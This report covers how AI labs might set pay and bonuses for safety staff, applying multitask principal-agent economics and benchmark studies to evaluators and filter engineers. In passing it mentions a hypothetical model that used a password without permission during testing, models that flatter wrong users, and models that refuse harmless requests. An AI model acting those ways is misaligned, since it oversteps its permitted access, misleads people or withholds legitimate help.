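# Compensation design for safety work inside AI labs

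## What safety staff at AI labs do and how they are paid

Compensation design for AI safety work means setting the salary, bonus, equity and promotion rules for employees who find and reduce the dangers of an AI company's models. Their employers are mostly frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some safety work has a measurable result, such as the percentage of attacks that a filter blocks, but much of the rest does not, which makes the pay hard to design. If a lab ties pay to measurable results, staff have a reason to neglect their other work, but if it ignores those results, it has to rely on the opinions of managers who often cannot see the work.

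### The kinds of safety work

Safety work at AI labs divides roughly into six kinds, and one person may do several. They are easier to compare using a hypothetical case in which a lab has trained a new model and wants to release it in six weeks.

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. For example, an evaluator might give a model a hundred laboratory problems like those a biological weapon maker would have to solve, then compare its score with those of trained biologists. The lab uses test results to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it would pose severe risks and need stronger protections. Most labs' policies describe such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

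Alignment researchers study how training shapes a model's aims and habits, and how to make these match what its developers intended. If a model tends to agree with users who are wrong, a researcher might suspect that training rewarded flattery, retrain a small copy on corrected data and check whether the habit goes away. Interpretability researchers study the computation inside the model. A researcher might search for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model states something false, suppress it and see whether the answers change. Such a project can take half a year and produce nothing to report.

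Safeguards engineers build protections around a model, such as a second model that reads each conversation and blocks instructions for making nerve agents. Incident investigators study what has already gone wrong. If a new model used a password without permission during testing, an investigator reconstructs from the logs how it got the password and checks whether the same weakness exists elsewhere. The law now requires some of this work. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, lists incident reporting and model evaluation among the duties that Californian and EU rules impose on developers.

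Any of these people may also object to the launch. For example, an evaluator might notice that the model scored low on the biology problems only because the test software cut its answers short, and ask for two more weeks. If the managers agree, the visible result is a delay. The rules that Kodama and Chen summarise include whistleblower protections, but objecting can still be risky. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings show the dangers of leaving labs to supervise themselves.

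### What the lab can and cannot observe

Economists would call the lab the principal, the party that sets the pay, and the employee the agent, the party whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. (In writing about AI, "agent" usually means a program that acts on its own.) The lab's managers can read the evaluator's report, but they cannot easily tell whether the evaluator spent three days trying to get a better performance out of the model or stopped at the first reassuring score, because the two reports may look alike. A launch after which nothing goes wrong doesn't settle whether the safety work was good, because the model may never have been dangerous, and nobody can rerun the launch without the safety work to find out.

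In this report, work is "measured" if its results enter a metric that the lab uses to decide pay or promotion, and "unmeasured" otherwise. The same task can be measured under one pay scheme and unmeasured under another. For example, a lab may count incident reports, but they become measured work only when the count starts to affect somebody's pay or promotion. Each kind of safety work has a part that a lab could measure and a part that would probably stay outside any metric.

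| Kind of work | What a metric could count | What would probably stay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Tests run before the launch date | Doubting a reassuring result and trying harder to overturn it |
| Alignment research | Score on a standard test of honesty | Looking for bad habits that no test covers yet |
| Interpretability | Papers, tools released | Dropping an idea that fails and telling colleagues why |
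| Safeguards | Share of known attacks blocked | Inventing attacks that are not on the list |
| Incident investigation | Reports closed, days to close them | Finding one cause behind several incidents |
| Objecting to a launch | Objections filed | A quiet warning that changes the plan early |

The countable part of safety work is growing, partly because of politics. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, and to hire external auditors, by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and they set no deadline for finishing the audits and no measure of their quality. A manager at one of these companies can therefore show by the new year that it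 has hired an auditor, but not that the audit is any good. If the company used the deadlines as performance targets, its staff would be measured on signing the contract but not on helping the auditor find problems.

### The parts of a pay package

Base salary does not change with the year's results. A bonus is additional cash that the company can base on a formula, a manager's judgment or the whole firm's results. Shares usually come as options, which give the right to buy stock at a price set in advance, or as restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over stock once the holder meets certain conditions. Vesting is the schedule on which the shares become the employee's own. Promotion to a higher grade normally raises salary and later share grants for as long as the person stays, so it can be worth far more than a single bonus.

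In a hypothetical offer, a researcher gets a salary of $350,000, a bonus of up to 15% of salary, and stock units worth $1.6 million that vest in sixteen quarterly parts of $100,000. If the share price holds steady, someone who leaves after eighteen months keeps $600,000 in stock and gives up $1 million. A full year's pay is at most $802,500, including a maximum bonus of $52,500, or about 6.5% of the total. If the whole bonus depended on a safety metric, the metric could change the researcher's pay by at most $52,500. A 15% rise in the share price would add $60,000 to the stock that vests in the same year.

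### What is public about pay

The published pay figures cover whole companies or other jobs, and none separates out safety staff. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports an advertised salary range of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic ("staff" is a senior grade). Stock adds much more. OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

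OpenAI's British arm had 110 staff on average in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, as Ingham (2026) reported from its accounts in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a digest of the *Guardian*'s story on the same accounts, lists £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares, so shares made up about two-thirds of the combined amount. A commenter on *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, a 2024 forum post, guessed that shares were also about two-thirds of pay for mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs, and that their total pay was $800,000 to $900,000 a year.

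A few enormous awards can pull averages like these well above what a typical employee gets. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Sanders and Schneier (2026) in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*. In 2025, OpenAI gave members of its research and engineering teams one-off cash bonuses that in some cases reached several million dollars, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted by CTech, a business news site. Staff have also been able to turn shares into cash before a stock market listing. OpenAI and Anthropic employees had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*.

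Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave the clearest view of how much stock employees hold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reached its total by multiplying the shares behind all outstanding options and stock units by the offer price of $83. That averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The prospectus does not break the awards down by employee, so the average does not show what any individual holds. The stock units accounted for about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee, and still required continued service. A 1% move in the share price changed the average gross holding by about $440,000, which is more than the top of the advertised salary range for a senior engineer. A recent hire would hold far less than the average, but even at a tenth of it, a 10% fall in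 the price would reduce the holding by more than that engineer's annual salary. These figures do not show how such stakes affect judgment.

### Pay terms in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A separate trust can elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company.

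The executives are paid more conventionally. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $18 million in 2025 and Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.4 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). In July 2026 both salaries doubled to $1.4 million. The board also promised them more restricted stock units, some conditional on their staying at the company and some on the listing. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, adds that the units pay out quarterly over several years after the listing, provided the two stay. Anthropic says it pays all seven founders equally, and their option and unit holdings are almost identical. Only the two Amodeis appear in its pay tables because the other five are not executive officers.

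The conditions that Reuters and Gerut describe are that the founders stay and the company lists, and neither depends on how safe the models are. Equal pay does at least remove one pressure, since no founder can earn more than another by hitting a target. SpaceX, which also develops AI, did set targets before its own listing in June 2026, and its awards show that a board can attach unusual conditions to shares if it wants to. Gerut reports that SpaceX gave Elon Musk two share awards that depend on its market value, one of which also requires a human colony on Mars and the other data centres in space.

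### Does any lab pay for a safety score?

Two news searches and one general web search in December 2026 found no frontier lab that publicly ties researchers' pay or promotion to a safety score. This is weak evidence that no such scheme exists, because US disclosure rules for listed companies cover the pay of top executives and directors, and a lab can keep its bonus formulas and promotion criteria for researchers private. The closest published scheme is Microsoft's, which links pay to security.

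Companies in general rarely link executive pay to AI in any way. In *AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty reports that the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 annual filings by US public companies in 2026 and found 58 companies that bring AI into executives' incentives. Only 12% of those, about seven, use an explicit AI metric. Most reward adoption. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social component of its annual plan with a metric for the use of AI tools, worth roughly 5% of the plan. The example closest to safety is a company that includes guidelines for AI use and the management of AI risks in one executive's personal goals, which are assessed by judgment rather than a formula. Haggerty also warns that a deployment metric may reward the rollout of tools that hardly anyone uses.

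Lab staff already have incentives, even without a published link between their pay and safety. Their shares gain value when the company does. Researchers also care about publishing. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which people accept salaries about 20% lower for industry research jobs that allow publication than for comparable jobs that forbid it. An interpretability researcher may therefore already favour a project that will produce a paper over one that will help with next month's launch. A safety bonus would operate alongside these incentives and could correct some of them.

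Suppose the lab with six weeks to go offers each safeguards engineer $40,000 if the filter blocks 99% of a list of 2,000 known attacks, up from 94%. The engineers now have to stop at least 100 of the 120 attacks that still get through, and they will probably work hard to do it. They may find the time by working longer days or skipping unnecessary meetings. But they may also take it from the afternoon one engineer used to spend inventing attacks outside the list, or from helping the evaluator whose test software cut the answers short. Displaced effort is effort that moves from unmeasured to measured work because only the measured work is rewarded. If criminals mostly use the attacks on the list, the change may be worthwhile. If the serious danger lies in an attack that nobody has written down yet, the lab has paid to raise its score while making the model less safe. Before tying pay to any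 safety metric, the lab therefore has to ask what its staff would do more of, and what they would do less of as a result.

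## How strong the incentive should be: the multitask model

The standard economic model of how a bonus shifts effort between tasks comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). It opens with a dispute over schoolteachers' pay. Supporters of bonuses for test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered. The model allows for both effects, and the best incentive strength depends on which matters more to the employer.

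### How the employee divides effort

Suppose a safeguards engineer has two tasks. The measured work, t1, is making the filter block more of the listed attacks. The unmeasured work, t2, is inventing attacks that the list lacks. Both are amounts of effort. The lab pays

a + b(t1 + noise)

where a is a fixed salary and b is the incentive strength, meaning how much pay changes when the metric changes by one unit. Noise is luck, such as a model update that happens to make the listed attacks easier to spot.

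The engineer's effort has a personal cost of

½(t1² + t2²) + γ·t1·t2

The squared terms make each further unit of a task more tiring than the last. γ (gamma) measures how much the tasks compete. Time spent on the filter makes inventing attacks harder if γ is above zero, but has no effect if γ is zero. At γ = 1, only the total amount of work matters, as if both tasks drew on a single pool of hours.

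The engineer also values the tasks for their own sake, at m1 per unit of measured work and m2 per unit of unmeasured work. Many older models assumed that nobody works without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this assumption is harmless when a job has one task but not when it has several, because a bonus can then displace work that people would do anyway.

The engineer keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

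b + m1 = t1 + γt2

m2 = t2 + γt1

Moving γt1 to the other side gives t2 = m2 − γt1, so each extra unit of measured work removes γ units of unmeasured work. Solving the two equations together gives the engineer's choice:

t1 = (b + m1 − γm2) / (1 − γ²)

t2 = (m2 − γ(b + m1)) / (1 − γ²)

When the tasks compete, a higher b raises t1 and lowers t2. Effort depends on the bonus only through the sum b + m1, so any other reward for measured work has the same effect. For example, if rival labs hire people for high filter scores, the engineer will put less time into new attacks even on a flat wage.

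### A worked example

Let γ = 0.5 and m1 = m2 = 1, so that the tasks compete moderately and the engineer cares about them equally. Let a unit of measured work be worth p1 = 1 to the lab. At b = 0.5, the lab then pays the engineer half the value of each extra unit of measured work. The table compares a lab that values unmeasured work three times as much as measured work (p2 = 3) with one that values the two equally (p2 = 1). The last two columns show the value of the work to the lab, p1t1 + p2t2, before subtracting pay and effort costs.

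| Incentive strength b | Measured work t1 | Unmeasured work t2 | Value if p2 = 3 | Value if p2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

As b goes from 0 to 1, measured work triples and total effort rises by half. In both labs, a manager would see a busy engineer and a rapidly improving score. But in the lab where new attacks matter most, the value of the engineer's work falls by a quarter. The manager can't tell the two labs apart from the metric, because the engineer makes the same choices in both.

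### The best incentive strength

Paying for a metric also exposes the employee to luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people dislike this and put the cost at ½rb²σ², where r is the employee's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the metric. The more risk an employee bears, the higher the salary the lab must pay to make up for it.

The best b maximises the joint surplus, which is the value to the lab plus the employee's own satisfaction in the work, minus the costs of effort and risk. Pay cancels out because it only moves money from the lab to the employee, and the two can use the salary a to divide the surplus however they agree.

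A small increase in b raises t1 by 1/(1 − γ²) and lowers t2 by γ/(1 − γ²) for each unit of the increase. The lab therefore gains (p1 − γp2)/(1 − γ²). The extra measured work costs the employee b per unit more than it gives in satisfaction, since otherwise the employee would have done it without the bonus. This cost comes to b/(1 − γ²), and the cost of risk grows by rσ²b. At the best b, gains and costs balance:

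(p1 − γp2 − b) / (1 − γ²) = rσ²b

which rearranges to

b* = (p1 − γp2) / (1 + rσ²(1 − γ²))

This is a special case of a formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive for more general costs. The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If p2 is greater than p1/γ, the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, so the best b is no longer positive. With γ = 0.5, the lab should stop paying for the filter score once effort on new attacks is worth at least twice as much as effort on listed ones.

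If rσ² = 1 and p2 = 1, then b* = 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. This is well below b = 1, where the work in the table is most valuable, because the table leaves out the engineer's cost of doing the extra work. The joint surplus is 2.00 on a flat wage, 2.10 at b = 0.29 and 1.50 at b = 1.

If p2 = 3, the formula gives b = −0.29. Taken literally, this means the lab would cut the engineer's pay for each improvement in the filter. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employee who can lower the measured result without effort would respond to a negative b by doing so. The practical value of b is then zero, and the lab pays a flat wage.

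Few labs will know p2, but the surplus is linear in p2, so a lab can put its average estimate into the formula. If it thinks 1 and 3 are equally likely, the average is 2 and the best b is zero. Setting b = 0.29 would add about 0.10 to the surplus if p2 is 1 but reduce it by 0.29 if p2 is 3. The lab would have to be more than 75% sure of the lower value for that bonus to give a higher expected surplus than a flat wage.

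Noise appears only in the denominator of the formula, so it can shrink the best b but cannot change its sign. A lab that runs its filter test ten times and averages the results will get a more precise score, but this does not help with the neglected attacks. The role of noise also has weaker support from data than the rest of the formula. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), Prendergast reviewed earlier research and found no convincing link between uncertainty and pay for performance. In a range of occupations, incentives were stronger where uncertainty was greater. This objection does not affect the case against rewarding the filter score when p2 = 3, because that case comes from the numerator.

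### Why a flat wage can be best even with a perfect metric

In the example, unmeasured work falls gradually as b rises. Holmstrom and Milgrom also study a more extreme case, in which the employee is happy to work a fixed amount of time and does not mind how they divide it between two tasks. No metric records one of the tasks, but the job is worth nothing if nobody does that task.

Suppose an evaluator is content to work 40 hours a week and has two tasks. One is running standard tests, which the lab can count perfectly, and the other is trying to overturn reassuring results. Suppose also that the value of the week is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a flat wage, the lab can ask for 20 hours of each, and the evaluator has no reason to refuse, so the value is 20 × 20 = 400. If the lab then adds $1 for each hour of standard testing, the evaluator earns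 the most by spending all 40 hours on the tests, and the value falls to 40 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus would make the evaluator work longer, but still only on the tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the flat wage beats every other linear pay scheme in this setting, even when one task is measured perfectly and the worker is indifferent to risk. This matters for AI safety because people often cite better measurement of a task as a reason to reward it. In this model, even perfect measurement of one task doesn't justify a bonus for it, because the other task is not measured at all.

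A dollar could have so large an effect only if the employee has no preference between the tasks. Most people who go into safety research presumably do care which problems they work on, and they would ignore a trivial bonus. But the worked example moves towards the extreme case as γ approaches 1. The more the two tasks compete for the same hours, the smaller the bonus needed to eliminate the engineer's unmeasured work. It takes a b of 1 when γ = 0.5, but only 0.11 when γ = 0.9.

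Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain some ordinary contracts. Commercial builders often agree to bonuses or penalties for finishing on time, but home remodellers seldom do, even though delays can be very disruptive for homeowners. A commercial client can specify and check the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get less care and courtesy. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because homeowners keep changing the plans, which would void any deadline. Similarly, a lab that rewards people for their own projects but cannot tell who contributed what to shared ones should expect them to put less effort into the shared ones.

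Data on sales staff and fast-food restaurants also fit the model, but they don't rule out other explanations. Anderson and Schmittlein, whose work Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, studied how electronics companies chose between employing their own sales staff and using independent agents on commission. The best predictor that a company would employ its own staff was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves give two different explanations of these data. In fast food, franchise owners typically pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of almost identical stores owned by the chain usually have no explicit incentive pay.

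In the multitask model, an employer can also restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the main one. An employee on a flat wage loses little pay by spending a day on private projects, so the employer has more reason to forbid them. Employees with weak incentives should therefore face more restrictions than those with strong incentives. A lab that pays safety researchers a flat wage could limit their outside consulting or stop other teams from borrowing them before a launch. Such rules suit activities that are easy to identify, but are less useful when the competing activity is another legitimate part of the same job.

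### Putting the tasks in different jobs

If the problem is that one person has both easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks, the lab could give them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse an employer who divides many small tasks between two workers with identical abilities. They conclude that only one person should be responsible for each task, that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker the rest, and that the worker with the measurable tasks should have stronger incentives and work harder. The employer can then pay for measured results without drawing anyone away from the hard-to-measure work, because the worker who earns the bonus doesn't do any of it.

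The model's obvious application in a lab is the choice between separate and embedded safety teams. An embedded safety engineer belongs to the group that builds a product, while a separate team has its own manager and work. An embedded engineer may share in a bonus for launching on time. The launch date is perfectly measured, but a search for new dangers is hard to measure and likely to delay the launch. This is close to the worst case in the model, and it favours taking the engineer out of the launch bonus and probably out of the product team.

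But a separate safety team does not solve the problem by itself. If its members earn a bonus for the listed attacks and are also supposed to invent new ones, they face the same conflict. Under the theory, the lab should split the safety team between people who improve scores on known tests and people who look for whatever the tests miss. A lab could also make that split inside a product team, provided that the person looking for new dangers had no share in the launch bonus.

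Whether engineers should specialise depends on γ. In the worked example with p2 = 3 and rσ² = 1, two engineers who both do both tasks on a flat wage produce work worth 5.33 and a joint surplus of 6.67. If they specialise, the one with the measured task gets a b of 0.5 and produces 1.5 units, and the other produces one unit of unmeasured work on a flat wage. Their work is then worth 4.5 and the joint surplus falls to 5.25. Specialising lowers the surplus here because, at γ = 0.5, doing more of the same task is more tiring than changing tasks. It gives the higher surplus only when γ is above about 0.9. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result assumes that the tasks are perfect substitutes in the worker's effort, which corresponds to γ = 1.

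They also warn that employers cannot always separate tasks. A lab can easily ask one person to invent attacks and another to repair the filter. Separating the job of running a biology test from the job of doubting its result is much harder, because the evaluator who ran the test is the one most likely to notice that the software cut the answers short. An embedded engineer may also learn about a risky design change weeks before a separate team would. The model assumes there are no such advantages. It also treats a second person's effort on a task as interchangeable with the first person's, so the advice to make one person responsible doesn't account for the value of an independent check.

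A manager's decision about how to divide a budget cannot be split between two jobs. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) model a manager who divides a fixed resource between a well-measured goal and a poorly measured one, and who knows things about the options that the employer does not. They show that the employer should hire someone who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the employer does, and then offer a strong bonus for the well-measured one. The bonus counteracts the manager's own preferences, which leads to a better balance between the two goals.

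Under the engineer's formulas, someone with m1 = 1 and m2 = 2 would spend all their effort on new attacks if they had a flat wage, and none on the filter. With b = 1, they would do 1.33 units of each. A lab that needs some of both could therefore give this person a bonus that would have ruined the work of the engineer in the table. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that such a manager is most useful when one goal is measured very well and the other badly, and when the manager's private knowledge is important. If all the measures are perfect, or all are useless, the employer is better off with someone who shares its priorities. They also expect these managers to be expensive, partly because employers compete for them and partly because the job requires choices they dislike.

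### Distortion as an angle

The metric discussed so far records one task and ignores the other, but most real metrics respond to several tasks in the wrong proportions. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a metric by its risk, which is the noise discussed above, and its distortion, which is the gap between what raises the metric and what raises the value it stands for. Distortion can be measured geometrically.

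Draw an arrow whose horizontal length is p1 and whose vertical length is p2. It points in the direction in which effort creates the most value. Draw another arrow with lengths g1 and g2, the amounts by which the metric rises for one unit of each task. The angle θ between the arrows measures the distortion:

cos θ = (p1g1 + p2g2) / (√(p1² + p2²) · √(g1² + g2²))

At 0° the metric rewards the tasks in the right proportions, and at 90° the work that raises it has no net value. The lengths of the arrows don't matter, because if the metric moves twice as much, the lab can halve b.

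Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, uses the angle θ to calculate how much surplus a bonus can produce. If effort on one task does not make the other harder, both tasks are equally demanding, and the employee is indifferent to risk, the best bonus on the metric achieves a share cos²θ of the largest possible surplus. The table applies this result to a lab with p1 = 1 and p2 = 3.

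| What the filter test contains | g1, g2 | Angle | Share of the best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed attacks only | 1, 0 | 72° | 10% |
| Listed and new attacks, equal weight | 1, 1 | 27° | 80% |
| New attacks with three times the weight | 1, 3 | 0° | 100% |

Changing what the test contains helps far more here than making it more precise. The 10% figure is too pessimistic for most safety staff, since the calculation assumes that people do nothing unless they are paid for it. The lab can use the better metrics in the table only if it can score work on new attacks, which is the task it could not measure in the first place.

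The distortion can also arise within a single task. In Baker's 1992 model, which Chaigneau and Sahuguet build on, the employee knows which actions will raise the metric and which will create value, but the employer does not. Suppose an engineer knows that, of the 120 listed attacks still getting through the filter, 60 are rewordings of the same harmless request. One new rule would stop all 60. Another attack on the list gives real help to a weapon maker and would take a month to stop. The bonus makes stopping the 60 far more attractive, although the engineer would be doing the measured task either way.

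The simple angle can mislead when tasks affect each other. Budde gives an example in which only one of two tasks creates value, the metric counts both equally, and each task makes the other easier. The angle is 45°, which implies that the metric achieves 50% of the best surplus, but the correct figure is 75%. Because each task makes the other easier, the best plan already includes some of the task that has no value of its own, so rewarding that task loses less surplus than the angle implies. The surplus depends on the effort people make, which depends on how hard they find the tasks as well as on the metric.

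Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds that the best metric is tilted towards tasks that the employee finds easy, rather than aligned with value. The working-paper version proves that an aligned metric is sure to beat an equally responsive one only if all tasks are equally difficult and none spills over into another. A lab should therefore be wary of weighting a score purely by how much each danger matters.

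Several metrics together can work better than one. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, shows that a well-designed set can remove the conflict of interest entirely if every metric in it is verifiable, so that a contract can rely on it. Safety work does not meet this condition when the only evidence is a colleague's opinion that someone asked a good question.

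### What changes when the assumptions change

The case against the bonus assumes that the tasks compete, that the bonus doesn't change the employee's own motives, and that those motives are strong enough to produce some unmeasured work. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time and shows the effect of introducing a bonus with b = 0.5, keeping p1 = 1 and p2 = 3.

| Assumption | Effort at b = 0 (t1, t2) | Effort at b = 0.5 (t1, t2) | Value to the lab |
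|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.33 | Falls from 2.67 to 2.33 |
| Tasks help each other (γ = −0.5) | 2, 2 | 2.67, 2.33 | Rises from 8 to 9.67 |
| The bonus also lowers m2 by half of b | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.5, 0 | Falls from 2.67 to 1.5 |
| No motive of their own (m1 = m2 = 0) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | Rises from 0 to 0.5 |

If γ is below zero, doing one task makes the other easier, so a bonus for measured work increases both. For example, an engineer who builds software to replay the listed attacks may be able to use it to try new ones in minutes. With rσ² = 1, the best b becomes 1.43. The lab should then pay more for a unit of measured work than that unit is worth on its own, because it also gets extra unmeasured work.

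This works only if doing one task makes the other easier for the employee. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best b depends on how the tasks interact in the employee's costs, and that an interaction in their value to the employer has no similar effect. A lab may need both a strong filter and a supply of new attacks before it can release a model safely. The tasks are then complementary for the lab, but an engineer still has to choose which one to spend time on.

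The third row adds motivation crowding-out, in which paying people for work weakens their own wish to do it. How often this happens is an empirical question that belongs with the evidence on bonuses. In the model, crowding-out acts like extra competition between the tasks. If m2 falls by half of b, the engineer gives up on new attacks at b = 0.5 instead of b = 1. Crowding-out can reduce unmeasured work even when γ is zero and the tasks do not compete for time. Each unit of b then adds one unit of measured work and removes half a unit of unmeasured work, so a lab with p2 = 3 gains 1 and loses 1.5.

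Staff with no motive of their own do nothing on a flat wage, so a bonus has no work to displace. The best b is then the usual one for a job with one task, p1/(1 + rσ²), which is 0.5 here. The bonus is worth paying, but it doesn't get any of the valuable unmeasured work done. The lab ends up with 0.5, compared with 2.67 from the motivated engineer on a flat wage.

Having some motive to do unmeasured work is not enough either. By the formula for t2, staff on a flat wage do unmeasured work only if m2 is greater than γm1. When γ = 0.5, an engineer who cares less than half as much about finding new attacks as about improving the filter will not look for any. A lab that defends flat pay should therefore be able to point to unmeasured work its staff already do. If it can't, removing the bonus won't create any, and the lab will have to change whom it hires, how it divides jobs or what it can observe.

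Competition for staff can push labs towards strong incentives even when the multitask model implies that weaker ones would be better. Chaigneau and Sahuguet summarise a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which employers cannot tell directly which applicants are most able. Employers offer more performance pay to attract the best applicants, and effort shifts towards whatever is easy to count. If labs compete in this way, one might adopt a safety bonus because its rivals had, although all of them would get better work without it.

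The shape of the bonus matters too. In the model, pay rises by the same amount for every unit of improvement, whereas the $40,000 bonus pays nothing until the filter blocks 99% of the list. An engineer therefore has an enormous incentive to block two more attacks when the filter is at 98.9%, but no incentive to improve it past 99%. One reason to prefer linear pay, given by Chaigneau and Sahuguet, is that employees who can make their results more or less variable can exploit any other formula. For instance, a team just below the threshold could try a risky change to the filter because it would lose no bonus if the change failed.

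Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the model best suited to compensation over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in jobs where results build up through steady effort. Work on a filter fits this description reasonably well, but a search for an unknown danger may produce nothing for two years and then a discovery that stops a launch. The value of that discovery may not be clear until long after the lab has paid that year's bonuses.

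## Testing a safety metric before pay depends on it

In the multitask model, a metric's faults are known, but a lab considering a new metric usually has to discover them. It can do most of this work in a few weeks, and should do it before anyone's pay depends on the metric, because after that the people who know the metric best have a reason not to report its faults.

### Five checks

The lab can begin by checking what the metric leaves out. Managers list the ten pieces of safety work they valued most in the past year, then mark the ones that would have raised the metric. Suppose the proposed metric is the share of listed attacks that a filter blocks, and only two of the ten would have raised it. The metric is then a very poor measure of the work managers valued, and a bonus based on it would draw effort away from the other eight. Published safety tests have similar gaps. *How Should AI Safety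 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of about 210 of them, found that 68% test only single exchanges with a model. Many models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of how it will act in that role.

To measure noise, the lab runs the metric several times on an unchanged model, varying details that should not matter, such as the scaffold, the software that passes instructions and tools to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial with 15 customer-service tasks in which changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 27 percentage points. Noise from running each task only once was about 13 points. The trial was very small and tested ability rather than safety,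 but a lab that paid a bonus for a ten-point gain on such a test would be rewarding mostly luck. Labs can't rely on benchmark designers to measure this noise for them. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The lab should also check whether people can raise the metric without improving safety. The easiest way is to give three engineers a week to raise the filter score as far as they can while making the model no safer. One might block every message that mentions chemistry, which would stop the listed attacks but also stop students from getting help with their homework. The lab would then know that it needs a second metric, which counts the harmless messages blocked. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared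 53 models and found that those that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

A lab can easily check a metric's delay against past cases by noting when somebody did the work and when the metric would have moved. If the gap is nine months and bonuses are annual, much of the reward will go to the wrong year, and some of it to people who have changed teams.

Finally, the lab has to decide who computes the metric. On most safety benchmarks, a second AI model, called the judge, scores the answers according to written instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, 2026) took five benchmarks and scored the answers to each one's questions with all five scoring methods. For one set of questions, the benchmark's own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another method rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. An employee who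 can choose the judge can therefore change the score greatly without changing the model. Someone whose pay does not depend on the result should fix the questions, judge and settings in advance.

### Five candidate metrics

The table applies these checks to five metrics a lab might consider. Published studies support much of the benchmark row, while the other rows are based mainly on how people produce each count.

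| Candidate | What it leaves out | Noise | Ways to improve it without improving safety | Delay | Who computes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Dangers and situations outside the test | Moderate, or high if the judge or settings change | Train on similar questions, choose a lenient judge, wait for a stronger model | Hours or days | Often the team whose work it scores |
| Vulnerabilities found in testing | How serious they are, and flaws nobody looked for | High, since a worse model has more to find | Report one flaw as several, search where flaws are common | Days or weeks | The finder, unless someone else sorts the reports |
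| Incident count | Near misses, and incidents nobody noticed | Very high when incidents are rare | Search less, define "incident" narrowly | Often months | Often the people an incident would embarrass |
| Deadlines met for safety reports | Whether the report is right | Low | Submit a thin report, negotiate an easy date | None | Anyone who knows the two dates |
| Published papers | Failed ideas, confidential work | High for one person in one year | Split a project into several papers, choose safe topics | Months or years | Outside reviewers accept them and the lab counts them |

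A count of vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret. If testers find 10 flaws one quarter and 20 the next, they may be searching better or the model may be worse. A lab can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so if it also found a third of all flaws, there are about 60. The teams have found 40 different ones, which leaves about 20. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

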